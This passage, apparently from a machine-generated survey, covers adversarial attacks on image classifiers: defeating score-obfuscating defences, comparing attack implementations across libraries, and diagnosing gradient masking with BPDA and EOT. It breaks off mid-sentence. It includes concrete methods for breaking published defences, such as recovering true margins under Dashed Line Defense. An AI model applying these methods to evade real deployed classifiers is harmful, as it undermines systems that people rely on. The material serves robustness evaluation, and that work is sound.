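An adaptive attack is designed with a particular defence in mind. Such attacks matter because AAA (2022), an earlier defence of this type, failed against a very simple one. AAA made the score rise in places where the true margin fell. Dashtbani and colleagues reversed the direction of the Square Attack whenever it got stuck, which raised its success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

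**Random Logit Scaling** multiplies the logits by a new random number at each query. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives a gap of 0.20 between the top two probabilities, and multiplying them by 10 gives a gap of almost 1. If an attacker accepts an image when the factor is small, most better images will then look worse.

With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence cut the Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 100% to 43.1%. In a separate test with 1,000 steps per attack, averaging ten queries per step raised the success rate only from 36.3% to 42.5%. With factors between 0.5 and 10, averaging raised it from 40.5% to 55.5%.

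Dividing one lead by another is a better response to this defence than averaging, because the random factor cancels. For the cat, the lead over the second class divided by the lead over the third is 1/2, whatever the factor. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, and an attacker can compute it from a single query. Testing the defence with such a ratio would be more informative than testing it with averaging.

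**Dashed Line Defense**, from Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, replaces the true margin with a misleading one. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow bands. In every second band, the reported margin rises as the true one falls:

| True margin | Reported margin | Square Attack's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.90 | starting point |
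| 2.8 | 0.96 | accept |
| 2.7 | 3.69 | reject |
| 2.6 | 1.02 | reject |

The attack is now stuck at 2.8, although both later images are better. On WideResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the defence raised accuracy under the ordinary Square Attack from 1.6% to 72.3%. The most effective adaptive variant, which sometimes accepts worse images, lowered accuracy to 60.9%. But the same variant left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so it is a weak attack even without the defence. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how the defence would fare against a strong adaptive attack.

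Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which kind of band an image is in. Their own formulas imply otherwise. In the lowest interval, with their default settings, one kind of band always gives reported margins above 1.8 and the other always gives margins below it. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore recover the true margin:

- If the reported margin is above 1.8, subtract 1.8 and divide by 0.7. For 3.69, this gives 2.7.
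- If it is below 1.8, subtract it from 1.8 and divide by 0.3. For 0.96, this gives 2.8.

For higher intervals, the attacker subtracts the start of the interval and then proceeds the same way. An attacker who recovered the true margins could run the Square Attack as if there were no defence. None of the adaptive variants in the paper uses this method.

Fu and colleagues also used only one attack, the Square Attack. They cited BlackboxBench as showing that it was the strongest, although Zheng and colleagues rank MCG higher.

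Gradient confusion, the defence by Javeri and colleagues described in the previous section, is deterministic, so repeating a query ten times and averaging the scores gives the attacker no new information. On ViT-B/16, the averaging attack succeeded on 24.0% of images, the direction-reversing attack on 30.1%, and the ordinary Square Attack on 33.8%. Javeri and colleagues give 30.1% as the worst case, but an attacker would use the ordinary attack because it succeeds more often.

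During Square Attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, a small enough step still lowers the true margin, so a test limited to 1,000 queries may understate what an attacker could do with more.

A label-only attacker can ignore all three defences. In Salmani and colleagues' tests, the label-only attack CGBA reached median ℓ2 distances of 1.21 and 1.6 on the two ImageNet networks with about 6,700 queries, below the ℓ2 budget of 5 used for ImageNet in the experiments on Random Logit Scaling. These defences can still help a service that limits or monitors queries, because they may force an attacker to make thousands of queries instead of about a hundred. Anyone testing whether the model itself is robust should remove the defence and attack the model directly.

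## Why attacks with the same labels differ in strength

A tester who has a model's weights can choose among dozens of attacks labelled gradient-based and iterative. Some of these attacks find perturbations several times smaller than others in the same norm, because the three labels don't specify most of an attack's design.

### The choices behind the labels

Two attacks with the same labels can differ in any of these ways:

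| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, margin loss, the true class's logit |
| Starting point | the original image (BIM), a random point (PGD), an image the model already gets wrong (an option in FMN) |
| Treatment of the gradient | used as it is (Carlini–Wagner), rescaled to a set length (DDN), replaced by the best step for the norm (BIM) |
| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, momentum, Adam |
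| Step size | fixed (BIM), shrinking on a schedule (DDN), shrinking when progress stalls (APGD) |
| Restarts | none, or several with the best result kept |
| Image returned | the last one, or the best one found |
| Code | the original, or a library's own version |

Another common loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which came with APGD. It divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

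$$\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is 1/2. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, as a distilled network roughly does, the DLR loss stays at 1/2, but the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

An attack's success can depend on which image it returns. Suppose the margin loss after four successive steps is 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.05. The attack fooled the model at the second and third steps, where the loss was negative, but code that returns the last image reports a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found a flaw of this kind in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks and ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). Any defence tested with that code may be less robust than reported.

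### Recombining the parts of known attacks

If attacks are made of interchangeable parts, one can ask which parts matter. Sheatsley and colleagues took eight known attacks apart and found these options:

- four losses: cross-entropy, DLR, the Carlini–Wagner objective and the true class's logit
- three ways of weighting the gradient's entries: DeepFool's, that of the early ℓ0 attack JSMA, or none
- three norms for the step: ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞
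- a random start, or none
- the tanh function for keeping pixels valid, or clipping
- four optimisers, including Adam and APGD's momentum method

That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm. Only eight of the 576 were already known.

They ran every attack for 1,000 steps, repeated the experiment ten times, and ranked the attacks within each norm by the budget needed to push a network's accuracy below 1%. These are some of the results for a normally trained MNIST network, with budgets on a normalised scale from 0 to 1:

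| Norm | Attack | Rank out of 192 | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | best new attack | 1 | 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with the DLR loss | 17 | 0.24 |
| ℓ∞ | BIM | 40 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with cross-entropy | 48 | 0.29 |
| ℓ∞ | PGD | 49 | 0.29 |
| ℓ∞ | weakest attack to get below 1% | 135 | 0.97 |
| ℓ2 | best new attack | 1 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 69 | 0.24 |
| ℓ2 | weakest attack to get below 1% | 88 | 0.35 |

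The ranks make the known ℓ∞ attacks look worse than they are. BIM ranked 40th but needed only about a quarter more budget than the winner, while the weakest successful attack needed more than four times as much. The difference is larger under ℓ2, where the best new attack needed half the budget of Carlini–Wagner despite having the same three labels. The new attack uses the DLR loss, clipping and APGD's optimiser, while Carlini–Wagner uses its own objective, tanh and Adam.

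That comparison is unfair to Carlini–Wagner, however, because its rank of 69 is for a simplified version of the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed the constant $c$ at 1 for every image, because searching for it would have made the attack too slow to compare with the others.

The ranking measure also has a problem. DeepFool and FAB never got accuracy below 1%, so they came 136th and 137th, although both reduced accuracy steeply with almost no perturbation. (FAB, or fast adaptive boundary, steps towards a linearised boundary as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the image back towards the original.) Both ranked behind attacks that needed far larger perturbations for most images, because they failed on a few images. This puzzled Sheatsley and colleagues, who switched to a measure that uses the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They took the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at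 each budget, then ranked each attack by the area between its curve and this lower limit.

They used the new measure on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four tabular datasets on phishing sites, network intrusions and malware. Rankings were fairly stable within a norm but did not carry over from one norm to another, least of all between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, the ranking on MNIST matched the one on Fashion-MNIST almost perfectly. The rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any other dataset under any norm.

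Adversarial training could greatly change how attacks rank. Under an ℓ2 budget on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the normally trained network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack that does well on an undefended network may therefore be a poor choice for testing a defended one.

### Which parts helped

Sheatsley and colleagues also compared the options for each part in pairs, under conditions such as a particular dataset or norm. Of 1,690 comparisons on normally trained networks, 1,536 were statistically significant. The tanh function lost all 86 of its significant comparisons. Random starts won 51 of 83, though they did badly under ℓ0, where changing every pixel at the start uses up most of the budget. Adam won about half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, more than any other.

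The results for losses were less expected. Lowering the true class's logit won 224 of 472 comparisons, cross-entropy won 161, and the Carlini–Wagner objective won 87. The last figure is weak evidence about the margin loss by itself, because the tested objective also includes the distance term, again with $c$ fixed at 1.

Several of these preferences changed on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairings on these networks, 45 percentage points more than on normal ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well on them because they were trained against PGD, which uses the same loss. Overall, only 334 of the 1,690 comparisons shifted by ten points or more.

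### Scoring attacks against the best known perturbations

Sheatsley and colleagues wrote all their attacks in one framework, which removes differences in code. Most testers instead download an attack from a library. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues therefore tested 102 existing implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. They kept the default settings wherever they could and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

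Their score compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved on each image:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. $A^*$ is the same area when each image has the smallest perturbation found by any attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the curve for $A^*$ reaches zero. An attack scores 1, or 100%, if it always finds the smallest known perturbation, and 0 if it finds no successful perturbation within $\varepsilon_0$.

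Suppose three attacks fool a model on four images, all of which it normally classifies correctly, with these ℓ∞ distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

The best curve reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0$ = 8. The area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above 8 counted as 8. That gives 4 for A, 4.5 for B, 6.25 for C and 3.75 for the best curve. The scores are:

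- A: (8 − 4)/(8 − 3.75) = 94%
- B: (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 3.75) = 82%
- C: (8 − 6.25)/(8 − 3.75) = 41%

All three attacks have a 100% success rate if the perturbation can be any size, so that rate can't show which is strongest. Comparing them at a single fixed budget can also be misleading, because their ranking can change with the budget. At ε = 2, B succeeds on two images and A on only one, but at ε = 4, A succeeds on three and B on two.

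The score depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. If someone added a fourth attack with distances of 1, 1, 2 and 8, the best area would fall to 3 and A's score would drop to 80% without any change to A. A score of 99% means that an attack is close to the best in the benchmark, but all the attacks there may be missing much smaller perturbations. Sheatsley and colleagues' measure has the same weakness. Its baseline is also easier to match, because it uses one attack for all images at a given budget rather than the best attack for each image.

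### One step, many steps and the score

These are some of the average scores under ℓ∞ on five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended:

| Attack | Implementation | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | original | many | 97.6% |
| BIM | Foolbox | many | 94.6% |
| PGD | AdvLib | many | 93.2% |
| APGD | ART | many | 77.5% |
| FGSM | five libraries | one | 62.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ version | ART | many | 62.5% |
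| DeepFool | Foolbox | many | 46.8% |

(Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, whichever class the model ends up predicting.)

FGSM is much weaker than a good implementation of BIM, as expected when comparing a single-step attack with an iterative one. But "iterative" is a poor predictor of strength, since iterative attacks rank near both the top and the bottom of the table. On a network with a certified defence, FGSM scored 84.1%, ahead of the iterative attacks FMN (80.0%) and DeepFool (79.5%). It used only about 60 of its 2,000 passes, because an attack that takes one step from the original image can adjust only ε.

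About three-quarters of the small gap between BIM and targeted APGD comes from one network, which Cinà and colleagues included because its activation function masks gradients. On that network, BIM scored 83.5% and targeted APGD 94.7%. On the other four, BIM averaged about 97% and targeted APGD about 98%.

An attack's average score can hide a failure on one network, as it does for FAB. AdvLib's version scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on those four networks but 0.6% on the one with masked gradients. Its success rate on that network was still 99.9%, but it found errors only with very large perturbations.

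In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues found that almost all of the best attacks make the size of the step independent of the size of the gradient, by rescaling the gradient or using the best step for the norm. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. But the attacks differ in several ways at once, so these patterns are weaker evidence than swapping one part at a time. BIM, which normally uses a fixed step, came within three points of the top under ℓ∞. Adam was the best optimiser in Sheatsley and colleagues' comparisons, while most of the leading attacks in AttackBench use plain gradient steps or momentum.

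### The same attack in different libraries

*Foolbox* had already warned in 2017 that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details and are not directly comparable. AttackBench shows how large the differences can be. These are the highest and lowest ℓ2 scores for several attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 96.4% (original and AdvLib) | 48.0% (Foolbox) |
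| APGD | 96.0% (original) | 54.3% (ART) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.5% (CleverHans) | 68.8% (ART) |
| BIM | 95.3% (Foolbox) | 23.8% (ART) |
| PGD | 94.9% (Torchattacks) | 29.4% (AdvLib) |
| FGSM | 36.0% (ART) | 35.9% (Foolbox) |

The best versions of the five iterative attacks were within two points of each other, so the choice of library mattered far more than the choice of attack. The weakest versions of BIM and PGD did worse than FGSM. FGSM hardly varied between versions because a one-step attack has no schedule, no restarts and no choice of which image to return.

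A library's attack can be weak under one norm and strong under another. AdvLib's PGD is the weakest under ℓ2 on this network, but it has the highest average score of any PGD version under ℓ∞.

The table leaves out Torchattacks' APGD, which stopped after one forward pass and never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 7.6% of images, presumably ones the network already got wrong. Its score should be 0 by definition, but the published score is 70.9%. The benchmark therefore seems to overstate the scores of some attacks that often fail, possibly including ART's Carlini–Wagner, which succeeded on 61.2% of images. This problem should not affect the scores of attacks with success rates near 100%.

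Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to specific choices in the code:

Two implementations of the same attack can differ in strength because they use different numbers of restarts. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code, which runs one restart by default, and about 26% with ART's, which runs five. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the 2,000 passes before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets. A tester who runs ART's version at one fixed ε, with no limit on passes, would not have this problem.

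**Passes per step.** ART's Carlini–Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass for their difference would be enough, so it completes fewer steps within the limit on passes. On the network in the table, it made 476 forward passes per image, compared with 801 for AdvLib's version.

**Loss.** On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and the original 36.2%. The scores under ℓ∞ were 97.0% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, whereas the original uses cross-entropy. (Their summary of the best ℓ2 attacks lists both versions under 95.9%, which looks like a mistake.)

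The loss probably isn't the whole explanation. DDN and BIM also use cross-entropy, and they scored 98.6% and 97.3% on the same ImageNet networks under ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, the original APGD and AdvLib's version were within about three points of each other on four of the five networks, and the original was ten points ahead on the fifth. Cross-entropy may weaken the attack only when combined with something else in the original code or in the way the benchmark runs it. Running the original with DLR on ImageNet would help settle the question, but the benchmark kept each implementation's default loss.

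Some implementations crashed in certain cases, such as Torchattacks' DeepFool on some labels and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN during projection. These faults are easier to notice than a badly chosen default, which produces a plausible accuracy figure that is too high.

AttackBench scores can also overstate how strong some libraries' attacks are in ordinary use. The benchmark records the best adversarial example that appears during a run, even if the code then returns a worse one.

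### What the norm label predicts

An attack's score in one norm does not reliably predict its score in another. On CIFAR-10, AdvLib's PDPGD was the best attack under ℓ1, with 93.2%, but scored only 39.3% under ℓ0. FMN was much more consistent, and its best versions scored between 85% and 91% in all four norms. A different attack led in each norm: σ-zero under ℓ0, PDPGD under ℓ1, DDN (tied with APGD) under ℓ2 and targeted APGD under ℓ∞.

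In a linear model, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget gains less by stepping along the gradient's signs than by taking an ℓ2 step, but the difference is less clear in real networks. When Sheatsley and colleagues measured perturbations in ℓ2, attacks that stepped along the signs beat attacks with ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 comparisons. The label "ℓ2" alone doesn't specify which kind of step an attack took.

The norm still matters for choosing an attack because it determines which published scores are relevant. The step label is useful mainly for ruling out FGSM as the only test. Neither study shows how useful the gradient label is, because both covered only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks and compare them by the number of forward passes alone. Both studies also left out attacks that must produce a particular wrong class.

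Scionis and colleagues also criticize the AttackBench score, which they call the Attack Optimality Index, for rating each attack alone. It therefore misses attacks that are mediocre on average but succeed where others fail. Their second criticism is that every attack gets the same number of passes, although some gain little after the first 100 or 200. Both points matter when a tester combines several attacks.

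### Choosing and reporting an implementation

Cinà and colleagues conclude that people who propose new defences should test them with attacks other than the usual ones. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also advise testers to audit an attack's code before relying on it. Few testers will read every line, but they can check the settings that caused the largest known gaps: the default loss, the number of restarts and whether the code returns the best image or the last. They can also run the attack on a public network with published results, using the same norm and number of passes, and see whether it finds perturbations of about the same size.

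A test report should name the attack, the library and the library's version, because "BIM, ℓ2, gradient-based, iterative" describes both the version that scored 95.3% and the one that scored 23.8%. Another tester can repeat the run if the report says "BIM from Foolbox 3.3.3, cross-entropy, best image kept" and gives the budget, step size and number of steps.

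## Checking whether a gradient-based attack has failed

A strong, correctly implemented attack can still fail if the model's gradients don't lead towards adversarial examples. Testers therefore need ways to tell a failed attack from a robust model.

### Where useful gradients go missing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes of gradient masking.

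Some defences put a non-differentiable step, such as JPEG compression, in front of the classifier. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the margin loss for a rounded value $u$ is $0.9 - 2u$. A pixel at 0.445 becomes 0.4, which gives a margin of 0.1 and a correct classification. Moving the pixel to 0.444 or 0.446 doesn't change the rounded value, so the exact gradient is zero and BIM never leaves its starting point. But a pixel at 0.455 rounds to 0.5, which lowers the margin to −0.1, so BIM misses an adversarial example only 0.01 away.

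Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. Each backward pass then returns a different gradient, so a step that helps the attack under one draw may not help under the next.

In the third case, the defence runs a long computation on the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so the gradient can vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left.

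Athalye and colleagues call these cases "obfuscated gradients" because they follow from the defence's design. Training alone can also mask gradients, as in catastrophic overfitting. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, since a gradient can be unreliable but still somewhat useful.

### Warning signs and when they mislead

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a similar list and adds that more iterations should increase success.

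**If a one-step attack beats an iterative one**, the iterative attack has probably become stuck, because it can correct its first step and should do better. This applies only when both attacks are run directly on the target model with the same norm and budget, since FGSM examples often transfer to other models better than BIM examples, even without gradient masking. An iterative attack can also lose because its steps are too short to use the whole budget. This sign doesn't appear after catastrophic overfitting, where PGD easily beats FGSM although the gradient at the original image is misleading.

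**A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** This suggests that the white-box attack has failed, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and do at least as well as one who doesn't. It happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack, but examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. The comparison can mislead if the black-box attack had more computation or a better loss. It can also miss a failure if the surrogate, the network used to create the transferred examples, is a poor match for the target.

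**Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget.** With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so adversarial examples certainly exist and any failure is due to the attack. But the attack must take enough steps, and large enough ones, to reach such an image. An attack that reaches 100% may still be poor, because it may need very large perturbations, as FAB did in AttackBench.

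**Success hardly rises as ε grows.** This suggests that the attack is failing, because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and many more. A working attack's success rate can also level off briefly if few images have their nearest adversarial example between two values of ε, so testers should try a wide range.

**A gradient-based attack has failed if random sampling finds adversarial examples that it missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Finding none is only weak evidence that the gradient attack worked, because random noise is a weak attack.

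**More steps do not help.** This sign is the most ambiguous, because the attack may be stuck or may have finished. Mądry and colleagues gained little from running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40, which fits either explanation. Trying another loss, step size or starting point is more informative.

A model can pass such checks and still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items on its broader checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied training methods that give extra weight to images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, almost all of these methods did better than ordinary adversarial training against 20-step PGD but worse against the strongest attack tried. The researchers traced the weakness to small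 gaps between the logits, even on easy images, rather than to a random or non-differentiable component.

### Five defences tested again

Uesato and colleagues reproduced the original tests of five defences and then ran attacks that they expected to be stronger. All the budgets are in ℓ∞:

| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original kind of test | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
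| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | transfer from the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | transfer from the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | transfer from the undefended network | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | transfer from 21 fixed patterns | 36% | gradient attack on the whole system | 1% |
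| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to make each input look more typical before classification. The guided denoiser is a neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. It won a competition in which the attackers didn't know which defence they faced.

The first four tests all used transfer attacks, which can fail simply because the surrogate differs from the target. The denoiser is differentiable from end to end, so ordinary PGD defeated the defense as soon as the attack included the denoiser. Backpropagation also defeated random resizing once the attack drew a new random pattern at each step, which lowered the average margin over many patterns.

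Only JPEG compression and PixelDefend required a way around the gradient. The rounding example shows why SPSA can provide one. With its usual distance of 0.01, SPSA compares pixel values of 0.455 and 0.435, which have margins of −0.1 and 0.1. The estimated slope of −10 is much too steep but has the right sign. ZOO's distance of 0.0001 gives a slope of zero, like the exact gradient.

On the adversarially trained network, PGD caused errors on 53% of images and SPSA on 49%, with about 4.2% misclassified only under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, so combining the two attacks would lower accuracy only from 47% under PGD alone to 46.8%. This is good evidence that the exact gradients were informative, although Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive". Both attacks used the same margin loss, so they could have missed the same adversarial examples.

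A later comparison of attack directions points the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small linear networks that squeeze many classes into fewer dimensions. The best ℓ2 perturbation for these networks has a formula, so the researchers could measure its cosine similarity to the perturbations that attacks found:

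| Network | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The Square Attack reached 0.55 on the larger network. A lower cosine doesn't necessarily mean that an attack failed, because a perturbation of equal size in every coordinate usually has a cosine below 1 with an ℓ2 optimum, even if all its signs are right.

Stevinson and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence that the weakness they study isn't specific to gradient-based attacks. PGD's high score is unsurprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the margin between two classes is the optimal direction. The comparison therefore shows that SPSA moves in roughly the same direction as PGD when gradients are reliable, but not what happens when they are masked.

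A gradient-free attack is most useful when the exact gradient is missing or misleading, the scores still change over short distances, and the tester has no good substitute for the gradient. Its failure is weaker evidence, especially on a slow system. For example, SPSA needs many queries, and each query to PixelDefend runs a lengthy optimisation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found more adversarial examples with more computation.

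### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues broke the same JPEG, PixelDefend and random-resizing defences with gradients. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that SPSA reached with almost the same budget.

For non-differentiable steps, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, and the backward pass replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. Many defences return an image close to the one they received, so the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In the rounding example, the gradient becomes −2 instead of 0, so the attacker raises the pixel, and an increase of 0.01 is enough to cause an error.

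BPDA's approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Keeping the real defence in the forward pass matters, because when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

BPDA also reduced the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded network from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the defence had made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it did not become robust to a stronger one.

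To attack randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several random draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the average slope for a pixel is 1, and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 1 and raises this to 84%. The designers of random resizing had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". EOT reduced their defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

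A third remedy, reparameterization, deals with vanishing and exploding gradients. The attacker searches only among images that the defence's long computation would leave unchanged, so they can skip that computation when calculating gradients.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

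Averaging can also expose masking that the warning signs miss. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals. The defence's own paper had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained sixteen noisy networks on ImageNet. All sixteen looked more robust than similar networks without noise under ordinary PGD, but were less robust when PGD averaged its gradients. In one case, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.9% without noise and 60.4% with it, but averaging over 25 draws reduced the noisy network's accuracy to 42.6%.

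### Attacks adapted to the defence

BPDA and EOT are not a complete test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks in their original papers, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques. One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

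The attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" were usually simpler than those in the defences' original evaluations. They targeted the whole defence where possible, or the one or two components that mattered most. They were also meant to use a loss that was easy to optimise and reliably indicated success. Some defences had survived because the original attack's loss could reach its best value without causing an error. Switching from PGD to SPSA doesn't solve this problem, because SPSA would optimise the same loss.

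Changing the loss can make a failed attack succeed. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that used a model of natural images to flag unlikely inputs. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. When they added a term to the attack's loss that rewarded likely images, PGD produced adversarial examples that were more likely under the model than the originals, and the detector caught none of them.

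Sometimes the right way to adapt an attack is to stop using backpropagation. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly, as the designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues found that when a loss is hard to differentiate, score-based or label-only attacks can work better than exact gradients, even if the attacker has the weights.

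"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it examined. The claim that a defence was "tested with an adaptive attack" is therefore weak unless the report explains which parts of the defence the attack targeted and why.

### Six automatic checks

Testers can automate some of the diagnosis. *Indicators of Attack Failure* identifies six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail and gives a check for each:

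| Problem | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable output | the loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Wrong image returned | the last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | return the best image |
| Run too short | the last ten steps bring 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a larger step size |
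| Wrong model attacked | the example fools the surrogate but not the target | include the whole defence |
| Bad local optimum | the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss |

The tester first checks a small sample of images for missing gradients and unstable outputs, because either problem would make a full run pointless. After fixing these, the tester runs the attack on every image and checks for the next three problems. If the attack still fails and none of the three appears, the tester runs it on a small sample with an unlimited budget.

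These checks would have caught the weak tests of the guided denoiser, which used adversarial examples that fooled the undefended network but not the full system. The first four remedies are fairly mechanical. The last two require someone to understand the defence and design a better loss, which Tramèr and colleagues say can't be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* also warns that a run without alarms does not rule out a stronger attack, just as software tests do not prove that a program has no bugs.

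### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

The recent study *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* shows why these checks are still needed. Its image classifiers learned by trial and error, guessing a class and receiving a reward if the guess was right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with ε = 7, compared with 5.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

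That budget is fourteen times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so such high accuracy is suspicious in itself. The researchers also ran ℓ∞ PGD, transfer attacks and the attacks in the AutoAttack suite, which include APGD and the Square Attack. They did not run SPSA or a label-only attack, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for this kind of training might reveal more weaknesses. Most of the advantage disappeared under the other attacks:

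| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| ℓ2 PGD examples built on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

(The study doesn't clearly state the norm for APGD and the Square Attack, but the figures resemble its ℓ∞ results.)

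Two results are clear warning signs of a failed gradient-based attack. A transfer attack beat the direct attack by more than 47 points, and accuracy under ℓ2 PGD barely fell as the perturbation budget grew, from 71.2% at ε = 0.5 to 69.1% at ε = 2.

The study's own figures also show how far the ℓ2 attack fell short. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 budget of 2, because its largest perturbations have an ℓ2 size of 1.74. The same reasoning gives three comparisons for the network trained by reinforcement learning:

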